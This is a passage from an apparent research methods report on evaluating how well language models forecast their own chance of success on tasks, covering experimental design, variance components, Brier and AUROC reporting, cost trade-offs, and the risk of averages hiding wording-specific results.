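This makes 4,000 runs and 20,000 forecasts. Two runs per combination are the minimum for separating run noise from interactions with wording.

The evaluator should keep the model version, scaffold, tools, time limit and scoring the same throughout, along with the information the model sees before forecasting. The forecasting prompt should describe the attempt precisely. For example, *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) asks the model for the chance of success in "a single direct attempt" without tools, self-correction or collaboration, and forbids it to start solving the problem. To study scaffolds as well, the evaluator would repeat the whole design with several of them and name the scaffold in the forecasting prompt.

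**Each forecast should have its own conversation, separate from the attempt**, because asking for confidence can change how the model does the task. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled as hate speech by 1.0. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as agents had to do more uncertainty reporting. The model should also see one item at a time, since grouping six tweets in a prompt lowered confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points.

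The evaluator should draw items at random within each task, without first removing those that earlier models always solved or always failed. The evaluator should also schedule runs and forecasts in random order over several days, so that changes in the service don't coincide with one wording or task.

**Analysing forecasts and outcomes together** would show whether forecasts are higher where success rates are higher. Both vary by task, item and item wording, so their covariance can be estimated at each level. Because runs and forecasts are sampled separately, random variation in either doesn't bias the covariance.

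Suppose the variance between items within a task is 0.010 for forecasts and 0.074 for success rates, with a covariance of 0.012. The item component of the difference (forecast minus outcome) is then 0.010 + 0.074 − 2 × 0.012 = 0.060, as in the D-study. The correlation between forecasts and true success rates is 0.012/√(0.010 × 0.074) = 0.44. A constant forecast would have an item component of 0.074, not much higher than the forecasts' 0.060, so an evaluator who analysed only the differences could easily overlook the information in these forecasts.

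The main results should include the variance components with their intervals, and calibration and AUROC both within and across tasks. Each Brier score should appear with its noise floor, and each AUROC with its ceiling. Princeton University also recommends reporting how much each item's results vary between runs, along with the worst outcomes. The evaluator should count missing forecasts separately for each wording and publish the individual forecasts and outcomes, so that others can recalculate the results for a different universe of generalization.

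### Cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost more than $47,000, or about $1.60 each. At that price, the 4,000 runs would cost about $6,300 per model. At one cent each, 20,000 forecasts made from the instructions alone would cost $200, so an evaluator should try to save money on runs first.

One option is to use the full design on only five items per task and run the other 20 once each, in a randomly chosen wording. This takes 1,200 runs and costs about $1,900. Mixed models can analyse the incomplete table, though the estimates of run noise and wording interactions would be less precise.

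Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 items from each of the nine benchmarks would give an Eρ² of 0.71 for $8,144, a saving of 83%. When they sampled 15 items per benchmark, the rank correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.93, and the top model was the same in 83% of samples. With five items, these figures fell to 0.79 and 64%. The savings apply to rankings of models and would not carry over to forecasts about single items.

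Their calculation also assumes that adding a benchmark costs nothing beyond its runs, whereas a new benchmark may need its own software, data and grading. If each item runs once, the most economical number of items per task is

√[(cost of adding a task / cost of a run) × (item variance + run variance) / task variance]

In the D-study example, if adding a task uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, the best number of items per task is √(100 × 0.160/0.010) = 40. A budget equivalent to 1,000 runs would then cover seven tasks of 40 items each. With five elicitation wordings, the standard error of average overconfidence would be 0.049, compared with 0.103 if the whole budget went to one task.

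The same reasoning can justify repeated runs even when the aim is to estimate an average. If writing and checking a new item costs as much as 15 runs, running each item about √(15 × 0.100/0.060) = 5 times is cheapest. Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate the variance components before choosing a design.

### When an average hides the user's condition

A forecast of a model's average success across prompt wordings can be far off for the wording a person actually uses. Suppose a model solves an item 90% of the time with each of four wordings and 10% of the time with a fifth, for an average of 74%. A forecast of 74% matches the average but is 64 percentage points too high for someone who always uses the fifth wording. An average would also hide a problem in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, where Mistral-7B gave almost no readable forecasts on some datasets with one of the wordings.

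The objection is right about reporting only an average, but testing a single wording solves the problem only if it happens to be the user's. An evaluator has to vary the wording to find out that the fifth one gives different results, and should report the results for each wording alongside the average.

If the user's condition is known, the evaluator should test it directly. The number of runs needed depends on the variance components. In the earlier example, with a wording variance of 0.02 and run noise of 0.10, an item's average over many other wordings has a typical error of √0.02, or 14 points, as an estimate for one particular wording. Five runs in that wording have the same typical error, √(0.10/5), and more runs reduce it. Giving the five runs and the average equal weight reduces the typical error to 10 points. A company with a single template can learn its effect with fewer runs by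 running many items once each, if the template affects them all in much the same way.

Averaging can also make a forecast look more stable than it will be in use. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) measured how consistently models classify users' states. For several measures, reliability was 0.93 to 0.99 for a single run and above 0.999 for the average of four runs. The study recommends the single-run figure as the realistic one for systems that run once. The same applies to self-forecasts. If a coding tool will ask the model for one forecast before each bug, the evaluator should report the reliability and Brier score of a single forecast, even if the evaluation collected ten.
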